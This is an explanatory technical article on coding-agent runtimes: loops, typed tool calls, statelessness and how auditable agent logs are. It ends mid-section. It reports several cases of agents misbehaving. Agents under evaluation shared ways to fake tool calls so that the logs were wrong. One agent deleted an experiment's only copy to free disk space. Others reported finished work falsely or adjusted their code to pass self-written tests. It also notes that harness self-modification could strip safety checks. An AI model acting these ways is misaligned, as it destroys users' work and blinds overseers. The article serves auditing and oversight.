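# The runtime of long-running coding agents: execution loops, typed tool calls, stateless operation and auditability

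## What a coding agent's runtime is and what auditing it requires

A coding agent is a program that carries out software work on request. Given an instruction such as "fix this bug", it searches the code, edits files and runs tests until the work is done or it reaches a limit. A language model chooses each action, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out. The runtime is the harness in operation. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes Codex's inner loop.

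A language model is a mathematical function with parameters fixed by training. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, building the reply one token at a time. The input text is called the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can use in one call. Instructions, file contents and earlier results must all fit within that limit.

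On its own, a model only produces text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. For this reason, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, hold that a model becomes an agent only when other software, called the harness, supplies at least a memory that carries information across calls and tools that act on the world. A tool is an operation the harness offers, such as reading a file or running the tests. The model requests a tool by writing its name and arguments, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the next prompt. Without this loop, the model would have to write an entire bug fix from its first prompt, without having seen most of the code.

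*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" in much the same way, for the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. This layer can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a teaching agent with 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which make up the loop. Using an inexpensive commercial model, Ark attempted ten small maintenance tasks once each and solved eight.

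### A running example

Suppose a large repository has one failing test, which checks that the program reads dates correctly. A developer asks an agent to fix the problem and tells it not to touch the database migrations folder. Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a live database, and a careless edit to one can damage data unrelated to dates.

The agent might list the files, search for the parsing function, read two modules, change a line, run the test, get a different error and carry on. A step is one model call, together with the tool calls it requests and their results. A turn runs from the developer's message to the agent's final reply and may contain dozens of steps. A session is the whole run of work and may include several turns and one or two restarts.

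If the ban on editing the migrations folder appears only in the prompt, it can influence the model's output but cannot prevent the edit. A sandbox, which confines the agent's programs to certain files and network addresses, does not prevent it either if the whole repository is inside the sandbox. Gertler and colleagues classify such an unauthorised edit as a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. A rule that the harness checks before every write would block it.

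The example also shows the difference between reliability and auditability. Reliability is whether the agent fixes the test and leaves everything else in order. Auditability is how well someone else can establish what the agent did, what information it acted on and who gave it permission. An agent can have either quality without the other, for example by fixing the test but leaving no usable record.

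### Where the design came from

In 2022 Yao and colleagues published ReAct, short for "reason and act", a pattern in which the model writes its reasoning, requests an action, receives an observation and repeats. Early implementations used free text, which the harness had to parse. Ark still works that way. Its instructions require the model to write a thought, an action and an action input on labelled lines. If a reply breaks the format, the harness prompts the model once for a correction and then stops. In 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API, which lets a developer declare each tool and its arguments in advance. The model then returns a structured request that software can check before running anything.

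The third influence was a guide for practitioners, *12 Factor Agents*. In it, Dex (2025) argued from his own work and from talks with company founders that the good products were mostly ordinary code, with model calls at well-chosen points. He urged builders to "own your control flow", meaning to write the loop themselves so that their code can exit it for certain kinds of request. His main complaint about existing frameworks was that many could not pause between the model's choice of a tool and the tool's execution. Without that pause, the builder must hold the process in memory while someone reviews the call, restrict the agent to harmless calls, or let risky calls run unreviewed.

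The guide's last factor tells builders to make the agent a "stateless reducer", a function from past events to the next action:

next action = f(event 1, event 2, …, event n)

Dex calls this factor "mostly just for fun", but the practical reasons for it appear elsewhere in the guide. If the list of events contains everything the agent needs, a program can save the list, resume from any point in it, or copy part of it to start a second attempt. The formula is slightly idealised, since a model that picks tokens at random may choose different actions given the same events.

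Some of the guide's advice is dated. Dex recommended agents of three to ten steps, twenty at most, because agents lost track of the task on longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects software-engineering runs that average 28 steps and other runs of up to 200. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out more generally that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve.

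### Three meanings of "stateless"

Writers on agents use "stateless" to describe the request, the harness process or the shell. Any one of these can be stateless while the others are not.

A stateless request carries all the history the model needs, so the provider doesn't have to store earlier calls. At step 30 of the date-parsing task, the request contains the developer's message, the ban on the migrations folder and whatever the harness has kept of the first 29 steps. Anything the harness leaves out has no influence on the model's next choice. Ark resends the task description every time, with a short summary of the files read and searches made, but includes full results only for the four most recent steps. Its requests would therefore still include the ban, but by step 10 they would no longer include the contents of a file read at step 3.

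A stateless harness keeps nothing essential outside the session log, so it can be replaced after a crash. Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, lacked this property. According to notes on a talk at the 2026 World's Fair of AI Engineer, a conference for software builders, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, and the session was lost when that container died. The new design keeps the session in an append-only log outside the harness, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* states that a whole run can be reconstructed from this log. Ark is stateless only in the previous sense, at the level of requests. It keeps its memory inside the running process, so a crash at step 30 loses the work.

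The shell is the program through which an agent runs typed commands. Some harnesses keep one shell open, and others start a new one for each command. With a new shell each time, a change of directory or a temporary setting is lost when the command ends, but edits to files remain. If the agent moves into the tests folder at step 12 and starts the test program at step 13, the program runs from the original folder and may find no tests. However, the log is easier to follow later because no command depends on a setting left over from an earlier one.

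### Why long tasks are hard

If a task needs N steps and each is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that all are correct is p^N. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they do about 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a baseline and notes that at 99% the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% this happens at 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task roughly ten times as long with the same chance of success.

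In real runs, a step is more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the mistakes. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. Taken at face value, these rates imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were scattered at random, a quarter of 28-step runs would have none. Because errors cluster, the share is nearer 43%, and the runs that do have errors have more of them on average.

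One wrong step doesn't necessarily make the task fail, either. If the agent's first edit to the date parser is wrong, the test fails again, the error message enters the next prompt and the model can propose something else. In the software-engineering runs, the agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues credit the environment, where failing tests and error traces expose mistakes that the reasoning misses. Agents that work through desktop applications get less of this help. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that when such agents were restarted from their own failed runs without any hint, the strongest models, including GPT 5.5, rescued fewer than a quarter of the runs.

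Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without recovery, about one run in ten avoids failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten do. They chose these numbers for illustration, but recovery also matters in the running example. The failing test gives the agent a steady chance to repair its date-parsing code, but no test covers the migrations folder, so a bad edit there could go unnoticed while the date test passes.

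Rahman and colleagues examined one run that the benchmark scored as solved, even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the experiment.

The record of a failed run often contains evidence that could have warned the agent. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to the annotations, something in 72% of the runs had contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Keeping a good log therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will use it, and whether the log is useful to an outside reader is a separate question.

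### Six tests of auditability

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish three terms that are often confused. Accountability is the goal of judging whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability is the system property that makes that judgement possible, and auditing is the work of reaching it from the evidence. Six tests show how auditable a runtime is.

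| Test | Question | In the date-parsing task |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the record include every action that matters, with approvals, refusals and retries? | It lists every attempt to write to the migrations folder, including blocked ones |
| Legibility | Can an outsider follow it in reasonable time? | A reviewer can find the step that changed the date format |
| Attribution | Does each action trace back to its cause and to whoever permitted it? | A reviewer can tell an edit the developer approved from one the agent made unasked |
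| Integrity | Would a later alteration of the record show? | Nobody can quietly remove the entry for a migration edit |
| Reproducibility | Can someone rebuild the session's state from recorded outputs? | An auditor can recover what the model had in its prompt before the edit |
| Timely review | Does the evidence reach a person who can still act on it? | The developer sees the proposed edit before it runs |

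A log's completeness depends on which fields it has as well as how many events it lists. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. For example, if the developer allows migration edits only after approval, a log that omits approvals cannot settle whether an edit was legitimate, however many entries it has. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

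Even with a full record of a run, a reader can fail to find the mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete runs and asked them to identify the first mistake. The best model found it in 26.8% of the software-engineering runs. A much smaller model trained for this task did better, so the problem may become easier.

When the harness contributes to a failure, the failure can be attributed to the wrong agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In the labels supplied with those runs, human annotators had mostly blamed a different agent.

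Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on four levels. At the lowest, anyone can change an entry undetected. The second level, an append-only log, rules out deletion and reordering. The third, a hash-chained log, adds to each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so a later change breaks the chain. The fourth adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. None of these levels guarantees that the entries were true when the system wrote them. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents under evaluation had shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such fakes, all on a small scale.

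Reproducibility here means replaying a run from its recorded outputs, not running the agent again, because the model may choose differently the second time. Nian and colleagues do not include it among their five proposed dimensions, which are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. They argue that any sixth candidate either reduces to these or only constrains how an audit is designed. The five may well be enough to establish what happened, but establishing why takes more. If the agent edited a migration, an auditor will want to know whether the ban on doing so was still in the prompt at that step, and can find out only if the record allows the prompt to be rebuilt.

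Nian and colleagues also measure timeliness by delay, so a system can count as auditable even if its violations take weeks to surface. That standard suits an inquiry into a past event better than it suits a coding agent, because a migration the agent edited may run against the live database within the hour. The developer's best chance to prevent the damage is the pause Dex asked for, between the choice of a tool and its execution.

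## The execution loop, step by step

A single turn of a coding agent may include hundreds of cycles in which it chooses a tool, pauses and then runs it. Bolin follows this cycle through one turn of Codex. When the developer sends a message, Codex builds a request mainly from instructions, tool definitions and a list of input items.

The instructions come from a file that the user names in the settings or, failing that, from a default text for the model in use. The tool definitions cover Codex's own tools, such as a shell for running commands, tools that OpenAI's servers provide, such as web search, and any tools the user has added. User-added tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside programs. The input items follow in a set order:

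1. A description of the sandbox, including which folders the agent can write to and when it should ask for permission.
2. Extra instructions from the user's settings file, if there are any.
3. Project instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, if there are any.
4. The current folder and the type of shell.
5. The developer's message.

Each item has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The first two items rank above the other three. In the date-parsing task, the ban on editing the migrations folder has the lower rank whether the developer types it in the message or keeps it in the project instructions. Moving it to the settings file would raise its rank without making it binding. The sandbox is binding, but only on commands run through Codex's shell tool. MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

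OpenAI's server then turns the request into a prompt, putting its own system message first, followed by the tools, the instructions and the input items. A log on the developer's machine can therefore contain everything Codex sent but still lack part of the prompt.

### One turn, from request to final message

The model replies with a request for one or more tool calls or with a message to the user. In outline, the loop is:

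```
items = [permissions, settings, project instructions,
         environment, user message]
repeat:
    reply = model(instructions, tools, items)
    add reply to items
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = check and run the call
        add result to items, under the call's id
```

Suppose the date-parsing task starts with all five input items, and each tool request comes with one item of reasoning. At step 1, the model receives the five items and requests a command that finds and prints the parsing function. Codex runs the command, and the list grows to eight items: the original five, the reasoning, the call and its output. At step 2, the model has the code in its prompt and requests a command that changes one line and runs the failing test. The output shows that the test now passes, and the list grows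 to eleven items. At step 3, the model returns a message saying that it has fixed the date parser. The reply contains no tool call, so Codex shows it to the developer and the turn ends.

The id lets a reader match each result to its request. The reasoning is harder to inspect, because Codex receives a readable summary and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

If the developer changes the agent's permissions partway through, Codex adds a new message to the end of the list and leaves the old one in place. It does this for speed, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. An auditor can also use the list to see which permissions the model had been told about at each step.

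*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a similar loop in six phases. The harness sets up the system prompt and tools (0), builds the context (1), calls the model (2), determines whether the reply is a tool request or a final delivery (3), collects the tool's result (4) and checks whether the history has passed a set length (5). If it has, the harness compacts the history before returning to phase 1. Sun and colleagues say that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, broadly share this structure.

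The loop checks for overflow right after the tool result because a result can be almost any size. A single test run may print thousands of lines, and without the check the next model call could exceed the context window and fail.

### What the loop fixes and what it leaves open

The loop's code fixes the order of operations, so ordinary software can act at several points. Before the model call, it can record the exact request. After the model replies and before the tool runs, it can refuse the call or ask a person. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists four checks for this point: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the call needs approval and whether the file path lies inside the workspace. After the tool has run, the harness can record the output or add to it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026)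 built a test harness that runs a quick check after every edit to a Python file and attaches any errors to the result.

The model's choice of action is open. At any step it may search, edit or stop, so the number of steps is open too.

The loop also has no control over what a command does once it starts. If the agent writes and runs a script that edits forty files, the harness handles the run as one call. A rule could keep the file-editing tool out of the migrations folder, but the script could still write there unless the sandbox blocked it.

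The order of operations within a step can vary. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that several run tool calls in parallel. Claude Code runs reads and searches in parallel, but by default runs edits and shell commands one at a time.

### Limits, errors and repeated calls

The short loop above can run indefinitely. Fan and colleagues limited each task to 300 steps. A step limit doesn't stop a command that hangs, so a harness also needs a time limit for each command, and often one for the whole run. Sun and colleagues limited each run to five hours, and 3.8% of runs reached that limit.

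An agent that hits a limit without warning may leave usable work unsaved or unreported. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, allows the model one last call to summarise what it has done. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness for desktop tasks that keeps the remaining budget in the model's view, so the agent can save its result before the budget runs out.

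The harness also has to handle errors carefully. A badly written one might crash if the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues' harness returns the error to the model as an observation, so the model can try another path, and the failed attempt appears in the history. This works only when the model can do something about the error. If the connection to the provider fails, the harness has to retry the call itself because it can't reach the model.

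A reply cut off at the length limit is harder to handle because a tool call inside it may look valid but be missing its end. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source harness, does not run any tool calls from such a reply.

Agents also get stuck in loops. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result. Requiring the same result is important in coding, where an agent should rerun the same test after each edit. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

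Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the loops do. Training one small model to avoid loops cut the share of runs that had them from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed. In a larger model, success rose by about seven percentage points. The small model's loops seem to have mostly wasted steps, while the larger model's loops probably made it fail some tasks.

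Harnesses handle repetition in very different ways. The table compares the July 2026 versions of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined with the harness of Fan and colleagues.

| Harness | What ends a turn | Response to repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A final message | None |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | A final message, or 100 steps | Stops at five identical calls; after 30 steps, a model also checks for loops |
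| OpenCode (open source) | A reply without tool calls; no step limit by default | Asks the user after three identical calls in a row |
| Hermes | A text reply that passes a check, or 90 steps | Warns after two identical failures; can stop after eight, but this is off by default |
| Pi | A reply without tool calls; no step limit | None, by design |
| Fan and colleagues | A final message, or 300 steps | Reminds the model after five identical calls in a row; stops after eight that fail |

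A rule that counts repeated calls but ignores their results can stop an agent that has good reason to keep checking whether a long build has finished. OpenCode avoids this by leaving the decision to the user, which is little help if the agent is running overnight. A rule that counts only consecutive repeats also doesn't catch an agent that alternates between two useless commands. The desktop harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* counts identical failures over the whole run and then refuses the next identical call.

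Refusing a repeated call stops it from running again but doesn't change the model's tendency to request it. When Chen and colleagues added a blocker that returned the earlier result, the small model still requested a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% without the blocker. An auditor can see from the log that the agent was stuck only if the log includes refused calls as well as executed ones.

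### Why a final message does not show that the task is done

In the pseudocode, the turn ends when a reply contains no tool call. This condition does not check the tests, the files or the developer's request, so someone still has to verify any claims in that reply about the work.

An agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that its work is correct. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, examined 2,157 final reports. Agents reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed stages and 73% of passed stages, so such a report raises the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.4. In another 26% of failed stages, the agent named specific failures and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 3% cited the time limit.

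An agent's final report may be more reliable when the agent admits a problem. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions and the delivered files. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but a reviewer with little time should probably start with the reports that claim success.

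An agent can also pass its tests and still fail the task. Both of Ark's failed tasks passed the tests the agent could see. Valente found that in one of them, the agent renamed a function but left another module using the old name, which a hidden test caught. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done", although the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed.

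Some harnesses add a check when the model tries to finish. If a turn has changed code and no test or other verification has followed, Hermes rejects the final message and sends the model back to work. Aider, an older open-source tool, runs a code checker and the tests after the model's edits and returns any failures to the model, up to three times by default. OpenHands, another open-source harness, can have a second model judge the finished run and start the agent again.

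This last arrangement is an outer loop around the first. *LoopsBench* (2026) found that without an outer loop, agents usually got through only the early part of a long chain of dependent work.

An exit check is only as reliable as the tests it runs. In *Multi-step SWE*, one agent reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written itself, even though this violated the written standard in its workspace. Hermes's rule would also miss a bad edit to the migrations folder, which has no tests.

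### Scripts, loops and self-modifying harnesses

A loop in which the model picks each action is one of several designs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and found that the model directs the work in nine. Agentless is at the opposite extreme, with a fixed sequence of ten scripts that pass files to one another. It finds the relevant code, asks a model for 20 separate patches by default and chooses one by majority vote. No stage can send work back to an earlier one.

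The advantage of such a script is that its builder knows in advance which stages will run and what each can do. An auditor can open the file between two stages and see where an error entered. In the date-parsing task, one check on the final patch would be enough to protect the migrations folder. Barbaste and colleagues note that Agentless was competitive with agent loops on an established set of bug-fixing tasks.

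The script works poorly when an early stage is wrong. If it picks the wrong file, all 20 patches will probably be useless. An agent in a loop can read the new error and look in another file, which is the main argument for letting the model choose the next step.

Many designs fall between the two. In Prometheus, the model chooses tools within each stage, while code decides when to move to the next, for example by checking whether the agent has reproduced the bug. Prometheus defines these transitions as a graph, which software can inspect and save. For a task whose stages are known, this keeps much of the loop's flexibility and gives the auditor a clearer record of why the agent moved to the next stage.

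A third approach lets agents or automated processes change the harness. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering, a system by Lin and colleagues. It starts with little more than a command line and revises the tools, memory and other components based on how earlier runs went. The resulting harness also worked with other model families. Most of the gain came from tools, memory and the code around the loop, and changing the system prompt alone did not produce it.

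This approach may replace a harness's outdated assumptions about models sooner than people would, but a process rewarded for finished tasks could also treat a safety check as an obstacle. If a rule keeps blocking an agent from editing a migration, removing the rule would look like an improvement.

If the harness changes only between runs, a person can review the new version and freeze it before use. An agent that can change its harness during a run may follow different rules at step 40 than at step 10, so an auditor needs a record of every change. Changing the harness between runs is much safer for work that someone may later have to account for.

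### What the code and version tell an auditor

An auditor who knows the loop's code can tell what a complete log should contain. Codex adds a result for each tool call under the same id, so a call without a result points to an interruption or a missing entry. The code also helps explain why a run ended. In the harness of Fan and colleagues, a run that stops after eight identical failures has triggered the repetition rule, and one that stops at step 300 has reached its step limit. The auditor can also work out from the code which checks a call must have passed. If a given version tests every path before its editing tool writes a file, the auditor can rule out that tool as the source of a forbidden edit and look at the shell commands instead.

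These inferences depend on having the right version and settings. For example, Hermes's hard stop is in the code but off by default. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) helpfully names Claude Code v2.1.50 and Codex CLI v0.105.0 and gives the models, context windows and approximate compaction thresholds for each.

Even an exact version number may not identify the prompt. In January 2026, Bolin described Codex's instructions for each model as part of the installed program. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July, Codex was fetching them from OpenAI's server while it ran, so two runs of the same version could have different instructions. A log must therefore include the instructions themselves, or a hash of them, as well as the version number.

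An outsider may know the version of a closed product without having its code. Barbaste and colleagues had to base their account of Claude Code on a copy of the source from March 2026, and they warn that the program Anthropic was shipping in July may differ.

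## Typed tool calls and what they record

The loop's code can check only what is explicit in the model's request. A typed tool call names the tool and puts each argument in a declared field, so software can check the request before running it and search for it in the log afterwards.

### From schema to result

A developer declares a tool by writing a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, uses schemas in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The harness that Fan and colleagues built has an editing tool whose definition, simplified, looks like this:

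```
name         edit_file
description  Replace an exact string in a file
arguments    path         text
             old_text     text
             new_text     text
             replace_all  true or false, optional
```

OpenAI's servers insert the tool definitions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. The definitions take up space in the context window, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. When the model calls a tool, the API attaches an identifier to the call, and the harness must return the result with the same identifier.

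Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, describe a toolkit for building coding agents that handles every tool call in the same order:

1. The model proposes a call in JSON.
2. The harness checks the arguments against the tool's Action, a class that lists the permitted fields and their types.
3. If the check succeeds, an executor receives the Action and does the work.
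4. The harness puts the output or the error into an Observation, which has declared fields of its own, and converts it to a form the model can read.

A malformed call never reaches the executor, so the executor doesn't need code to handle a missing path or a number in place of text.

In the log, an ActionEvent contains the call and the model's stated reasoning. The response can be an ObservationEvent for a successful result, a UserRejectObservation if the user refused the call, or an AgentErrorEvent for an error by the agent or the harness. Each event has an identifier, a timestamp and a source, so an auditor can list every refused call with a simple search. Approvals are harder to find because the event types that Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues list include one for a rejection but none for an approval. A reader would have to infer an approval from the surrounding events.

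### Parsing actions out of free text

For models that cannot produce typed calls, OpenHands writes the schemas into the prompt as instructions and uses text patterns to extract the calls from the reply. Ark does much the same.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how a harness can let a model report a tool's result when no tool has run. The study tested 13 mostly older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Its harness checked for a final answer before checking for an action, so when a reply contained both, it accepted the answer and never ran the action. The model had in effect guessed the tool's result and reported it as fact. The share of runs that reported a result when no tool had run ranged from 0% to 42.5% across models. Among the commercial models, 462 of the 469 runs without an executed tool call had an action and a final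 answer in the same reply.

These rates describe the combination of model and harness. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. The harness also gave the models the tools' names without their argument names, so some passed "duration" where the tool required "duration_minutes". A stricter parser would fix much of this, for instance by rejecting any reply that contains both an action and an answer. Typed calls leave less room for parsing errors because calls and messages arrive as separate items.

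### Constrained decoding and strict schemas

A schema in the prompt makes a well-formed call likely. Constrained decoding makes it certain, as long as the reply runs to completion. At each position, software works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

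Suppose a time limit must be a whole number, and the model gives 70% probability to tokens that start a number and 30% to a quotation mark, which would start a piece of text. The software removes the quotation mark and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7, but the model can still produce the wrong number.

OpenAI calls this strict mode and describes calls without it as "best effort". Strict mode requires the schema to forbid undeclared fields and list every declared field as required, although a field can accept an empty value. If a developer leaves the setting out, OpenAI's newer API tries to convert the schema. If it can't, it uses non-strict calls and reports this in its response. The developer's code alone therefore doesn't show whether a call was constrained, so a log needs to record the setting the API returned.

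The shell tool that Bolin published for Codex is non-strict. Its schema declares the command as a list, but the sample call in the same article passes a string, "cat README.md". The sample may be simplified, but a non-strict schema allows this mismatch, and the harness has to convert the value or reject it. The difference can affect safety because a list can name one program and its arguments, while a string usually goes to a shell, which may parse it as several commands.

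*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four errors: calling an unavailable tool, inventing an argument name, omitting a required argument or giving it the wrong type, and putting a wrong value in a valid field. An ordinary validator can catch the first three. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the argument names match and that each value has the declared type.

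Calling a tool that the harness doesn't offer can still ruin a run if the model doesn't recover from the rejection. When Fan and colleagues gave their weakest model only a shell, it kept calling file tools that had been removed. On a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls.

Schema validation does not detect a wrong value of the right type. Gurram measured the effect of such errors by intercepting the first call of a run and changing one argument to another valid value, such as Manchester in place of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs a correct answer became wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Tool design can reduce the opportunities for such errors. For example, OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for a value their code already has.

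The experiment also supports keeping arguments in a searchable form. Gurram's figures come from software that compared the logged arguments and results with the original request. When three language models instead judged the final answers against short task descriptions, their judgments showed errors rising by only 2.5 points. His logs kept both the arguments the model had written and those the harness had run. If they had kept only the arguments the harness ran, an auditor would have blamed the model for a change the harness made.

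### Whether a forced format costs accuracy

Developers have worried that requiring a model to follow a format worsens its reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Among the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting a model reason freely before it wrote the formatted answer recovered most of the loss.

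*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most such losses come from unfair comparisons, in which the prompt or the expected format changes along with the constraint. They prove that if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed and the schema allows the correct answer, enforcement cannot make that answer less likely. For an answer of T tokens,

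P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most one, so the result is at least P(correct). In tests on eleven open models, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same.

The proof doesn't cover a constraint that changes the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect is then unpredictable. This could explain some of the large losses elsewhere, if the models had to reason inside the JSON. All three groups mainly used questions with short answers, so their results are only weak evidence about coding agents. A coding agent usually reasons before it writes a call, which worked best for Lee and colleagues. For a current commercial model, strict schemas for ordinary tools probably reduce performance very little. For a small open model, the effect is worth measuring.

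### Checks that typed fields allow

Once a path has its own field, the harness can apply rules to it. Fan and colleagues' harness follows any links in a path to its destination and rejects the path if that destination is outside the project. The migrations folder in the running example is inside the project, so this rule alone would not protect it. Also comparing the destination with that folder's path would protect it, even from an edit that reached the folder through a link with an unrelated name.

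The harness also rejects edits to an existing file unless the agent has read the whole file, or created it with the file-writing tool, during the session. It stores a fingerprint of the contents at each read and rejects the edit if another program has changed the file since. These checks stop the agent from overwriting work it hasn't seen. They also let an auditor infer from a successful edit through this tool that the log should contain either an earlier full read or the call that created the file. The edit alone doesn't show whether the file's contents were still in the prompt at the time.

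A third kind of rule depends on the tool's name. Fan and colleagues mark tools such as file search as read-only, meaning that they don't change the project or the harness's own state. The harness runs up to eight of these calls at once because they can't interfere with each other. The web-fetching tool is also marked read-only, although a request to a web address can carry information out of the project.

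### The same edit in two forms

Suppose the date parser expects the month first and the failing test expects the day first. The agent can fix it with the editing tool. Modelled on Fan and colleagues' tool descriptions, the log record would look roughly like this:

```
call    id            call_21
        tool          edit_file
        path          src/dates.py
        old_text      %m/%d/%Y
        new_text      %d/%m/%Y

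result  id            call_21
        status        ok
        diff          - return strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")
                      + return strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
        changed_file  src/dates.py
        diagnostics   none
```

The agent can make the same change in the shell with sed, a standard program for replacing text:

```
call    id            call_21
        tool          bash
        command       sed -i 's|%m/%d/%Y|%d/%m/%Y|g' src/dates.py

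result  id            call_21
        exit_code     0
        output        (empty)
```

Both calls satisfy their schemas, but the only important field in the second contains a program, and the schema requires only that it be text. A person can read this particular program and see which file it targets. Software applying the path rule would have to interpret shell commands, including ones that build a file name while they run.

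The results differ even more. The editing tool returns an error if the old text is missing, or if it appears more than once and the agent hasn't asked to replace every copy. The sed command exits with code 0 whether it changes one line, ten lines or none, so its record would be the same in each case. Fan and colleagues' harness doesn't track which files a shell command touches, and the automatic check for Python errors doesn't run after shell commands.

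A slightly more ambitious command shows the risk to the migrations folder:

```
grep -rl '%m/%d/%Y' . | xargs sed -i 's|%m/%d/%Y|%d/%m/%Y|g'
```

This command rewrites every file in the project that contains the old format, including any old migrations. The word "migrations" appears nowhere in the call or the result, so neither a filter on the command's text nor a later search of the log for that word would find such an edit.

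Fan and colleagues tell the model to run the version-control commands "git status" or "git diff" after a shell command if it needs to check what changed. It would be better for the harness to make the comparison itself, since the model may not do so. The harness would have to compare the files before and after each call, because an ordinary "git diff" combines the effects of several commands and leaves out new files that Git isn't yet tracking. With this comparison in the log, the shell version would record changes to the project nearly as well as the editing tool does, though too late to prevent an edit.

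### Persistent and fresh shells

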